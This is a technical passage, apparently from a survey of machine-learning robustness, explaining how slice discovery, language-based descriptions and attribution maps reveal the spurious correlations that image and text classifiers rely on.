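Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10 so that the label and prediction can compete with the embedding in assigning examples to slices. Suppose the model calls a sick patient healthy, and there are two candidate slices in which 90% of patients are sick. The model calls 90% of patients healthy in slice A, but only 10% in slice B. With $\gamma=1$, the label and prediction favor slice A by a factor of 9. But Domino typically uses embeddings with 128 dimensions, and a slightly better fit in each dimension multiplies to a far larger factor, so the embedding would almost always determine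 the patient's slice. With $\gamma=10$, the factor in favor of A is $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, and slice B would have to fit the embedding about 19% better in every dimension to outweigh it. A large $\gamma$ gives slices with more errors but may make them less coherent, meaning that their examples have less in common that a person can recognize. A small $\gamma$ does the opposite. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to raise $\gamma$ if the slices contain too few errors and lower it if they aren't coherent enough.

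The slices also depend on where the procedure starts. Starting from clusters of embeddings gave slices that mixed errors with correct predictions, so Domino starts each slice from a single combination of true and predicted label. After fitting 25 slices, it returns those with the largest difference between labels and predictions, $\sum_c|b_j(c)-a_j(c)|$. In a two-class task, this difference is 2 for a slice of only missed diseases but 0 for a slice that is half missed diseases and half false alarms, even though every prediction in both slices is wrong. The ranking therefore works only if the earlier steps have put different kinds of error in different slices.

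Domino needs only predictions and an outside embedding, so it works on a model whose internals are inaccessible. But the outside network may not represent the feature that the model uses. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that a model's own activations were much more competitive when the weakness came from a correlation than when it came from rare examples or wrong labels, presumably because a model that relies on a feature has to represent it.

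Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed a simpler alternative, PlaneSpot, in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. PlaneSpot reduces each image to two dimensions, then clusters the images, taking the model's errors into account.

### Amplifying the correlation first

A model often learns both the intended feature and the spurious one, which makes the clusters less distinct. To address this, *FACTS* ("First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice"), by Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, trains a second model on the same data with a heavy penalty on large weights, which forces it toward a simple rule. If the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one, that rule will use the spurious feature.

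Just Train Twice would use group labels to choose how heavy the penalty should be, but FACTS needs only class labels. For each candidate penalty, FACTS takes the model at its peak training accuracy and measures how much the probabilities the model assigns to the correct label vary within each class. It keeps the penalty that produces the most variation, because a model that follows only the shortcut should be confidently right about most examples in a class and confidently wrong about the exceptions. In one experiment on photographs of objects in six kinds of surroundings, an ordinary model's training accuracy differed by only 0.001 between examples that followed the correlation and examples that broke it, compared with 0.23 for the amplified model.

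FACTS then fits a separate mixture model to each class, using CLIP embeddings and the amplified model's raw output scores. Domino uses only the predicted label instead of these scores, which discards how close the model came to a different answer. The scores can identify a minority example that the model classified correctly, and in these experiments they separated the groups far better than predicted labels did.

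However, the amplified model is not the one intended for deployment. Its failure on a slice shows that the data contain an easy correlation that a simple enough model would follow. The original model may not follow it, so one still has to measure that model's accuracy on the slice. FACTS also assumes that the easier feature is the spurious one, which the data cannot guarantee, as the digit example showed.

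### Two recent methods

The methods above cluster the data or draw a boundary around a region, but they don't directly optimize for coherence, which is whether the resulting slice means something to a person. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines coherence as a quantity that an algorithm can optimize. Its method, MCSD, connects each validation example to its $k$ nearest neighbors in CLIP's embedding space. The manifold compactness of a slice is the average number of these neighbors that also lie in the slice. If $k$ is 10 and eight of each image's neighbors are in the same slice, the compactness is 8. For images scattered at random through a large dataset, it would be close to 0.

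Counting neighbors replaces the more obvious measure, variance, which is based on how far examples lie from their average and can mislead. In CelebA, blond men are a narrower group than blond people in general, yet their embeddings have a higher variance (39.6 against 36.2). Counting neighbors allows for a slice with an irregular shape, such as a long curved band in which each example is close to the next but the ends are far apart.

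With $q_{ij}=1$ if example $j$ is among the nearest neighbors of example $i$ and 0 otherwise, MCSD gives each of the $n$ examples a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_j\,q_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n.$$

The first term rewards high loss, the second rewards coherence, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The slice consists of the $\alpha n$ examples with the largest weights. Removing them and running the method again gives the next slice. MCSD needs a loss but no class probabilities, so it also works for tasks other than classification. It returned night scenes when applied to a system that detects pedestrians and traffic lights in driving scenes. Among CelebA's blond people, a random sample from its slice showed only men, the known minority group.

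On chest X-rays, the slices were coherent but harder to interpret. The slice for sick patients consisted of frontal views, and the slice for healthy patients consisted of views from the left side. The model may use the angle of the image as a sign of illness. If so, the sick patients it misses should share the angle it associates with health, but checking this would require comparing accuracy on all frontal and all side views.

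Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that an outside network such as CLIP has no connection to how the model under study reached its predictions. Their method requires a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts a list of human-named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from these concepts alone. CB-SLICE takes only the misclassified validation examples. For each concept, it sets the concept to absent and then to present, and measures how much the class prediction $\hat y$ changes:

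$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\Vert\,\hat y\big)+\hat c_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\Vert\,\hat y\big).$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. The method keeps the concepts with the largest average effect in each class and clusters the errors by the model's scores for those concepts. Two additional terms encourage members of a slice to share true concepts and predicted concepts. CB-SLICE explains a slice by reporting the concepts that, if altered, would most change which examples belong to it.

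On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE found a slice of errors that group labels would miss. It contained landbirds that the model classified as waterbirds, mainly because it wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the birds annotated as medium-sized are waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its failures. CB-SLICE can also find slices where the model predicts every important concept correctly but still gets the class wrong, which usually indicates a combination that was rare in training.

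The method is limited to concepts that someone has supplied. For Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues added the background to an existing list of 112 bird characteristics, so the spurious feature was on the list when the search began. Supplying concepts is less demanding than labeling groups, since nobody has to say which concept is spurious, but the method can't identify a scanner artifact that nobody thought to annotate.

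### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Someone still has to work out what the examples in a slice share. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people do this correctly. They trained a model to recognize objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20 slices. For comparison, the researchers made another 20 sets by drawing at random from the photographs in which the model had missed the object.

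The 15 participants were computer science students with some machine learning experience. Each saw 12 of the 60 sets, without knowing which method had produced them. For each set, they looked at 20 photographs with the model's misses marked, and described a group they thought the model did badly on. Three participants saw each set, which gave 180 hypotheses.

To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they matched the description, then went through the best matches by hand and kept up to 40 that fit. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on photographs of the object in general. They left out 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs.

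| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Random errors did surprisingly well, perhaps because a weakness that causes many errors will often show up in a random sample of 20. The study covered naturally occurring weaknesses of any kind, so a correct hypothesis did not have to identify a shortcut.

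All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. How well a description fitted the slice barely predicted whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the description, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for Domino and PlaneSpot overall. Earlier evaluations had often treated coherent slices as evidence that a method worked.

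The likely reason is that these methods select for errors. Suppose the model misses 30% of all trains, and also 30% (60) of the 200 trains photographed in snow. A method that favors errors could return a slice containing 15 of these misses and 5 snowy trains that the model recognized. The model does no worse in snow than elsewhere, but someone looking at this slice could conclude that it does, because every photograph shows snow and the error rate is 75%. The slice is coherent and its error rate is accurate, but it is an unrepresentative sample of trains in snow. With CB-SLICE, the error rate of a slice can't show whether the model does worse on a group, because the method clusters only errors and the rate is always 100%.

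The remedy is to write down the description and then measure accuracy on everything that matches it, including examples outside the slice. Ideally, the method would never have used these examples. In the snow example, the error rate on 40 randomly chosen snowy trains would be around 30%, and the hypothesis would fail. This test does require labeling a group, but just one, after the search has produced a candidate.

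### Where slicing fails

If the held-out data contain no minority examples, the shortcut causes no errors to group. A small minority group can be missing by chance. If one image in 2,000 belongs to the group, a random validation set of 2,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none. The balanced validation set of Waterbirds can hide this problem, and Konforti and colleagues replaced it with one drawn from the training data.

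Memorization has the same effect on training data. An ordinary network can fit the exceptions one by one while still relying on the shortcut for new inputs, as the accuracy difference of 0.001 in the FACTS experiment illustrates. Early stopping and amplification counteract this. The usual solution is to search for slices in data that the model has not trained on, but any minority examples set aside for this purpose can't be used for training, which matters when there are only a few dozen.

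Some apparent errors come from wrong labels rather than from the model. If 2% of the labels in the running example were wrong, the number of apparent errors would rise from 71 to about 110, and the minority group's share would fall from 17% to 11%. Sorting by loss makes this worse, since a good model's loss is highest where the label is wrong. Among the Amazon reviews, d'Eon and colleagues found that those with the highest loss were almost all mislabeled, including one that called a CD "a waste of money" but had a rating of four or five stars. Looking for coherence helps if the wrong labels are scattered at random, but not if annotators made the same mistake repeatedly. For people whom CelebA labels as not blond, Domino's slice consisted largely of women with brown or blond hair, at least some of whom were mislabeled.

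Errors are even harder to group when a model relies on several shortcuts at once. Just Train Twice and EIIL put all the exceptions in one group. FACTS can find several minority groups in a class, but assumes that each example has at most one spurious attribute. Plumb and colleagues trained models with known weaknesses on synthetic images and found that the number of weaknesses in a model affects how well these methods work. One shortcut can also hide a model's reliance on another. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies on both the chest drain and a marker that one ward puts on its images, and either is enough for the right answer. If each is misleading in 5% of images, independently of the other, both are misleading in only 0.25%, or 5 images out of 2,000. The model would look accurate on patients without drains as long as their images had the marker, and a slice of its errors would contain too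 few examples to reveal either feature.

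## Describing failures in words

When people look at a slice of errors, they often disagree about what the images share, as the study with COCO photographs found. A program that names the shared feature would save them from having to identify it themselves. Most such programs use a second model that connects images with language, so they can find only what that model can express, and they inherit its mistakes.

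### Matching pictures with phrases

Domino embeds photographs with CLIP, which consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Training moves the embeddings of an image and its own caption closer together, and those of an image and an unrelated caption further apart. A program can then compare any image with any phrase, even if the two never appeared together in training. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

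Eyuboglu and colleagues were the first to use this to describe slices automatically. Once Domino has found a slice, it averages the embeddings of the images in it. It then subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase $t$ from a fixed list whose embedding $z_t$ fits the remainder best:

$$\arg\max_{t}\; z_t\cdot\big(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}\big).$$

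The subtraction matters because the most obvious feature of a slice of landbirds on water is the birds. A simplified embedding might have only two numbers, one for how much an image resembles "bird" and one for "lake". If the slice average is (0.8, 0.5), the best phrase is "bird". Subtracting the average for all landbirds, say (0.8, 0.1), leaves (0, 0.4), and the best phrase becomes "lake". Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and the individual numbers don't have such simple meanings.

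Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this on photographs, using weaknesses whose names they knew. When the weakness came from a correlation, Domino ranked the right name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 41.0% of cases, and in the top ten in 55.4%. Some of the failures presumably happened because Domino found the wrong slice, rather than because it chose the wrong phrase for the right one.

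### Keywords from captions

A fixed list can't contain a feature that nobody thought of. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, avoid the list by having a captioning model write a sentence about each image. Their method, Bias-to-Text or B2T, works on one class at a time:

1. Collect the validation images of the class that the classifier got wrong, and caption each one.
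2. Extract up to 20 keywords from the captions, each at most three words long.
3. Use CLIP to score each keyword by how much better it fits the wrong images than the correct ones.

For a keyword $a$, the score is

$$s(a)=\operatorname{sim}(a,\mathcal D_{\text{wrong}})-\operatorname{sim}(a,\mathcal D_{\text{correct}}),$$

where $\operatorname{sim}$ is the average cosine similarity between the keyword and the images in a set. (The published scores seem to be multiplied by 100, since a difference between two cosines can't exceed 2.) The third step removes words that merely describe the class. Captions of misclassified waterbirds often contain "bird" or "species", but these words fit correctly classified waterbirds equally well, so they score close to zero.

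On Waterbirds, the keyword "bamboo" scored 2.85 for the waterbird class. To check such scores, Kim and colleagues ranked the waterbird images by their similarity to each keyword and computed an AUROC (the same measure as the X-ray classifiers' AUC). The AUROC for "bamboo" was 0.29, meaning that a correctly classified waterbird was more similar to the keyword than a misclassified one only 29% of the time. For words such as "bird", the AUROC was close to 0.5. Across keywords, the correlation between score and AUROC was -0.95.

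This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because both numbers come from the same CLIP similarities. The score compares the average similarities of the misclassified and correctly classified images, and the AUROC compares their ranks, so the two would agree closely even if CLIP recognized bamboo poorly. The classifier's accuracy on the images associated with each keyword is more informative. Kim and colleagues report it in a longer list, where the scores differ slightly from those in their main results.

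| Class and its overall accuracy | Keyword | Score | Accuracy for the keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, 75.6% | forest | 2.12 | 61.5% |
| | branch | 1.20 | 35.7% |
| Landbird, 89.9% | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4% |
| | beach | 2.83 | 74.7% |
| | species in flight | -0.92 | 44.4% |
| Blond, 86.0% | man | 1.22 | 38.2% |
| | player | 0.42 | 27.8% |
| | actress | -1.28 | 83.3% |

The classifier is less accurate on groups described by high-scoring keywords, but the score doesn't reliably indicate how much less accurate. "Player" scores far lower than "man" even though the classifier is less accurate on it, and "species in flight" has a negative score despite an accuracy of 44.4%. One likely reason is that the score averages over all errors, so a feature that appears in only a few of them hardly changes it, even if the classifier nearly always fails when the feature is present. Some of the accuracies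 may also be computed from very few images.

### From a keyword to a shortcut

The keyword describes the group that the classifier gets wrong, so the shortcut is usually the opposite of the keyword. For example, "bamboo" appears among misclassified waterbirds because the classifier relies on water to recognize them, and "man" appears among misclassified blond people because the classifier associates blond hair with women. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote.

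The opposite of a keyword is not always obvious. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, B2T returned "flower" for ants that a classifier had mistaken for bees. The classifier probably treats flowers as evidence for a bee, so "flower" is itself the shortcut for the predicted class.

Shortcuts are harder to detect from captions when the classifier fails on images that lack the spurious feature, because captions seldom mention what an image doesn't show. For example, a classifier that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax misses patients who don't have one. B2T takes its keywords only from captions of misclassified images, so "drain" would probably never become a candidate for the pneumothorax class. It could still appear in captions of healthy patients whom the classifier misclassifies as sick, if some of them have drains. *LADDER* (2024), another method that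 uses language to find slices, defines an error slice as the images in a class that lack some attribute, and gives pneumothorax without a chest tube as its example. Its largest gains over earlier methods were on medical images.

A keyword may also have nothing to do with a shortcut. B2T returned "bee" for some ImageNet photographs of bees that were mislabeled "fly". In photographs of household objects from around the world, it returned "cave" for wardrobes that the classifier missed. The wardrobes were in dark rooms in poor households and may have looked unlike those in the training data.

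### Starting from possible cues

B2T and Domino need errors to describe. Another approach has a language model suggest what might mislead a classifier, then measures whether it does. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) applies this to multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. For each kind of object, GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often appear in photographs of it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. Further questions to GPT-4 filter out unsuitable proposals, such as parts of the object itself. An object detector that accepts arbitrary names then scores every image for each remaining cue.

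The next step uses the $K$ images with the highest score for a cue and the $K$ with the lowest, where $K$ is 50 or 100. All of these images contain the object. SpurLens asks the model under test whether it sees the object, in three different wordings, and computes

$$\text{gap}=\Pr(\text{yes}\mid\text{object, cue})-\Pr(\text{yes}\mid\text{object, no cue}).$$

It repeats the comparison on images without the object, where the answer "yes" is wrong. In each case it keeps the cue with the largest gap. The table gives averages over COCO's object classes.

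| Model | Object present, cue present | Object present, cue absent | Object absent, cue present | Object absent, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Every entry is the share of "yes" answers. The models missed more objects without the cue, and reported absent objects about 5 to 23 times as often with it. Qwen3.5, released in February 2026 and the newest of the five, had the smallest gaps on COCO, but its recognition gap on a subset of ImageNet was 13.8 points, about twice that of the older Qwen2-VL.

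Picking the largest of many measured gaps overstates its size. Suppose a model recognizes an object in 90% of images, and none of 20 cues affects its accuracy. With 100 images containing each cue and 100 without it, each gap has a standard error of about 4 points. If the gaps are independent, the largest will be about 8 points on average. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that they were statistically significant, but the sizes in the table are probably still somewhat too high. Measuring the cue with the largest gap again on fresh images would correct this.

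Images with and without a cue may also differ in other ways. For example, a fire hydrant in a warehouse might be partly hidden. In one experiment, Hosseini and colleagues removed differences in the object's visibility by deleting the parts of each image that showed it before the model processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO images with the cue and 15.1% of those without it, so visibility is less likely to be the whole explanation.

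Hosseini and colleagues also tried the standard group-annotated benchmarks on models that had not been trained for those tasks. On CelebA, Qwen2-VL recognized blond hair on 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women, whereas earlier classifiers trained on CelebA often scored below 50% on blond men. On Waterbirds, a Qwen model correctly classified 96.0% of landbirds on land but only 64.0% of landbirds on water. They caution that the pasted birds look artificial, which could itself cause errors.

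*CUBIC* (2025) looks for shortcuts in a linear classifier trained on image-text embeddings, without needing errors or a list of suspected biases. It takes the embedding of a label that all the images share, such as "bird", and measures whether the presence of a concept moves that embedding toward one of the classes or only along the classifier's decision boundary. A concept that moves it toward a class is a candidate shortcut.

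### Associations in image search

In some uses of a model, no result counts as an error. If someone searches a collection of portraits for "person", every result is correct, but the model may still favor some people over others. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for such preferences in models like CLIP, which rank images by how well they match a query.

SPELUNKA captions every image in the collection, and a language model extracts "entities" from the captions, which can be objects, settings or descriptions such as "smiling". SPELUNKA then merges entities with the same meaning and compares how often each one occurs among the top-ranked images and in the whole collection. It repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data and reports an entity if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. For most of the published results, the difference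 also had to be at least 5 percentage points.

When searching FairFace, a collection of face photographs, for "person", the model AIMv2 over-represented Asian women by 18.7 points, Asian men by 16.9 and smiling people by 12.3. Parent and colleagues repeated the search in a second collection of faces. They could compare 15 associations across several models, and 14 had the same direction in both collections. The exception was in a version of CLIP, which ranked smiling people lower in the first collection and slightly higher in the second.

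The most convincing test used a feature that the researchers had added themselves. They made a random half of a set of television photographs black-and-white and searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was black-and-white, which would happen by chance about once in a million searches. Because they chose the altered images at random, no other difference between the photographs can explain this. SPELUNKA correctly ranked "black-and-white" as the strongest association.

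The Waterbirds test provides weaker evidence. SPELUNKA extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" from the captions, which shows that the captioner mentions backgrounds but not that any model relies on them. The paper's headline figure, an average AUROC of 0.93, measures how well a classifier can use images' similarity to the 16 strongest entities to predict which images rank in the top 5%. This confirms that the entities are related to the ranking, but it doesn't measure how many known shortcuts the method recovers.

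Parent and colleagues prove that the captioner can be unreliable without reversing the result. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a caption mentions an entity when the image contains it, and $\beta$ the probability when it doesn't. Then, on average,

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

For example, suppose the captioner mentions a smile for 60% of smiling faces and, wrongly, for 10% of the others. If 30% of all faces smile and 50% of the top-ranked ones do, the captions mention a smile for 25% of all faces and 35% of the top-ranked ones. The observed difference is 10 percentage points instead of 20, but it has the right sign.

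However, the proof assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for top-ranked images as for the rest. A captioner with the same associations as the model under test would violate this. For example, 30% of faces might smile in both sets, while the captioner mentions 80% of the smiles among top-ranked faces and 60% overall. If it also mentions a smile for 10% of unsmiling faces in both sets, its captions will mention one for 31% of top-ranked faces and 25% overall. This 6-point difference passes the 5-point threshold, although the true difference is zero. Using several captioners, as Parent and colleagues did, helps only if they don't all make the same mistake.

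### Labeling concepts in text

A shortcut in text may involve a topic that no single word captures. An early method, *Discover, Explanation, Improvement* (2022), explained a slice of errors by the linguistic features that occur much more often inside it than elsewhere. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, instead had ChatGPT identify concepts in reviews, such as food, music or price. They kept the frequent concepts that should not affect the answer and had ChatGPT label every review for them. On reviews that people had already labeled for the concept "service", ChatGPT agreed with the human labels 90.4% of the time, while the human annotators agreed with one another 92.9% of the time.

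For positive and negative reviews, their measure of bias toward a concept $c$ is

$$\big[A_{+}(c)-A_{+}(\text{no }c)\big]-\big[A_{-}(c)-A_{-}(\text{no }c)\big],$$

where $A_+$ and $A_-$ are the model's accuracy on positive and negative reviews. If the model treats a concept as a sign of praise, the concept will raise accuracy on positive reviews and lower it on negative ones. The two effects can nearly cancel in the overall accuracy. In film reviews, a small language model's accuracy was 88.9% with music and 91.6% without it, a difference of under 3 points, but the bias was 12.1 points.

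Changing the training data gives better evidence that the correlation is the cause. When the researchers removed restaurant reviews so that every remaining one about food was positive, the bias for "food" rose from -0.7 to 14.9 points. The bias for most other concepts also changed in the expected direction, although it fell for music in film reviews.

The researchers also hid the ten words most strongly associated with each concept and retrained the model. The bias fell only from 12.1 to 8.3 points for music, and from 11.6 to 10.3 for style in shoe reviews. This suggests that searching for suspicious words would find only part of such a shortcut, since there are many other ways to mention music or style.

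### Missed and invented features

All of these methods fail if the describing model has no words for the feature. When Kim and colleagues tried B2T on chest X-rays, its captioner produced phrases such as "broken nose". For satellite images, it produced captions such as "city from the air", which were true but useless. Better captioners may fix this, but captions are unlikely to mention the faint traces a particular camera leaves in an image.

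Even for ordinary photographs, the candidates depend on which model proposes them. Five captioners all led B2T to "man", "forest", "bamboo" and "beach", but only one led it to "rainforest" or "lake". Hosseini and colleagues compared GPT-4's proposed cues for COCO objects with those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. About 43% of Gemini's proposals had a near-equivalent on GPT-4's list, and 38% had nothing closely related. They find the overlap reassuring, and it does suggest that the strongest cues don't depend on the choice of model, but it also means that a single model misses many plausible candidates. Their filters also remove anything without clear boundaries in the image, such as sunlight. They say their goal with SpurLens is to be right about the cues it reports, not to find them all.

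They also measured how often the object detector was wrong about a cue. People checked the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked images for a sample of cues. They disagreed with the detector on 11% of the highest-ranked images for COCO and 16% for ImageNet, where the cue should have been present. On the lowest-ranked images, where it should have been absent, they disagreed on 4% and 5%. These errors had little effect on the results. For 20 COCO objects, gaps based on human labels had a correlation of 0.988 with the automatic ones.

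Captioners make systematic errors about gender, which are more dangerous than occasional errors. *Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns and colleagues, 2018) found that captioning models exaggerate biases in their training data, choosing words such as "man" from the setting rather than from the person's appearance. *Hide and Seek* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. Nine of the ten captioning models it examined tended to use male words when an image contained a tie, and seven tended to use female words when it contained a cake. Suppose a classifier fails on people who wear ties, regardless of gender. B2T might then report "man", and if CLIP also associates ties with men, its score would appear to confirm the mistake.

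The model that describes the failures can also make the same mistakes as the model under test. In the ImageNet experiment, Kim and colleagues used one version of CLIP as the classifier and another to score the keywords. For ants, the keywords included "flower", but also "bee", "spider" and "beetle". Some of the photographs may have contained these animals, but the captioner may also have mistaken the ants for them, as the classifier did. In that case, the keywords repeat the classifier's error without explaining it.

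*ViG-Bias* (2024) first computes which image regions the classifier used, then has B2T or Domino describe mainly those regions. This could help when the captioner can name the spurious feature but would otherwise describe something more prominent. It doesn't help if the captioner lacks a word for the feature, and it depends on finding the right regions. According to *ConceptScope* (2025), Domino, FACTS and ViG-Bias all assume a single strong bias in each class, typically one that covers more than 75% of the class's images.

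Another response is to treat the description as a hypothesis and test it. *GH-ESD* (2025), designed for object detectors, generates hypotheses about failures, has a vision-language model locate each one in specific image regions, and then tests them statistically. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) goes further by having a language model run its own experiments on the classifier. A person can also check the groupings directly. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Wald and colleagues had an algorithm choose which of a toxicity classifier's errors to show an annotator, who decided whether each one belonged to a given slice. For several slices, labeling 2 to 10% of the examples was enough for competitive accuracy. This takes more work than automatic captioning, but an annotator can recognize a pattern that a captioner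 would not mention.

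## Attribution maps over the input

A classifier that relies on chest drains must get that information from the pixels that show the drain. An attribution map is meant to identify such pixels without captions or a list of possible cues. It scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it contributed to a particular output. The scores can be overlaid on an X-ray as colors, and if the highest-scoring region covers the drain and not the lung, the model may be using a shortcut. Computing a map requires the model and an input, but no labels.

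Let $F(x)$ be a model's score for some class when the input is $x$. The simplest map is the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if pixel $i$ changed slightly:

$$M_i^{\text{grad}}=\left|\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline $\bar x$, often an all-black image, and adds up the gradient along the straight path between them:

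$$M_i^{\text{IG}}=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Suppose an X-ray has only two features, the density $a$ of a shadow on the lung and the brightness $t$ of a hospital tag, and the model computes $F=a+3\min(t,1)$. For an image with $a=1$ and $t=2$, the score is 4. The gradient is 1 for the shadow and 0 for the tag, because the score stops rising once $t$ reaches 1. The tag therefore looks irrelevant, even though it contributes 3 of the 4 points. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, attributes 1 to the shadow and $2\times 3\times\tfrac12=3$ to the tag, since the gradient for the tag is 3 along the first half of the path from the baseline to the image and 0 along the second. These attributions add up to 4, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's.

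For an image without the tag ($t=0$), the gradient is 1 for the shadow and 3 for the tag, while integrated gradients gives 1 and 0. Integrated gradients always gives zero to a pixel that equals the baseline, however strongly the model would respond to a tag there. The plain gradient can in principle be nonzero for a missing tag, but it measures the effect of each pixel separately, and a real tag changes hundreds of pixels at once.

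### From single maps to clusters

The best-known success of attribution maps comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined two accurate classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. It used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's output among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this down to the pixels. In photographs of horses, the maps for a deep neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for an older type of classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag weakened the older classifier's "horse" prediction, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to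 "horse".

To notice such a shortcut, someone has to look at a map for an image that contains the tag. Ten randomly chosen images have about an 89% chance of including the tag if it appears in a fifth of the images, but only about a 10% chance if it appears in 1%.

Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which computes a map for every image, shrinks the maps to a common size and clusters them. It builds a matrix $S$ of the similarities between maps and a diagonal matrix $D$ of each map's total similarity to the others, then computes the eigenvalues of $I-D^{-1}S$. In increasing order, the number of eigenvalues before a large jump indicates the number of clusters. For example, if four maps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83, and the jump after the second indicates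 two clusters.

SpRAy found four clusters for the horse photographs. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one cluster, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two, they highlighted the source tag, with upright photographs in one cluster and wide photographs in the other. SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps by hand. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the borders, and the network had learned to recognize airplanes partly by the plain blue padding. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

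A person still has to recognize what the maps in a cluster have in common, but doesn't have to inspect every map. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* notes that SpRAy can also cluster attributions to a network's deeper layers. This may separate features that overlap in the image, such as an object's shape and its color, although people can't view these attributions as maps. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes current tools for running SpRAy on a whole dataset.

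### Features that are highlighted but not used

A highlighted tag doesn't prove that the model relies on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained some models on images where 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats were partly covered by a translucent watermark, some on images where the watermark appeared on half the dogs and half the cats, and some on images without watermarks. The first group learned the shortcut, with an AUC of 0.92 on images with the same correlation but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

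The maps hardly reflected this difference. With all five attribution methods, the watermarked area received roughly twice the average importance when the watermark was present, regardless of which images the model had trained on. Among models trained with watermarks, the watermark's presence in the test image explained 61 to 70% of the variation in the area's importance. Whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2 to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't involve a model, gave similar maps.

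Part of the reason may be that integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i-\bar x_i$. With a black baseline, this favors bright pixels, and the watermark brightened the image. Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that darker pixels had larger values, without changing the pictures themselves. Integrated gradients then gave the watermarked area less importance in both groups of models trained with watermarks.

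Clark and colleagues ignored the sign of the attributions, so their measure can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. A signed map might reveal more about what a model learned. Their result doesn't overturn the horse finding, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by cutting and pasting the tag. Without that step, the highlighted corner would have been weak evidence.

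### When nobody suspects the signal

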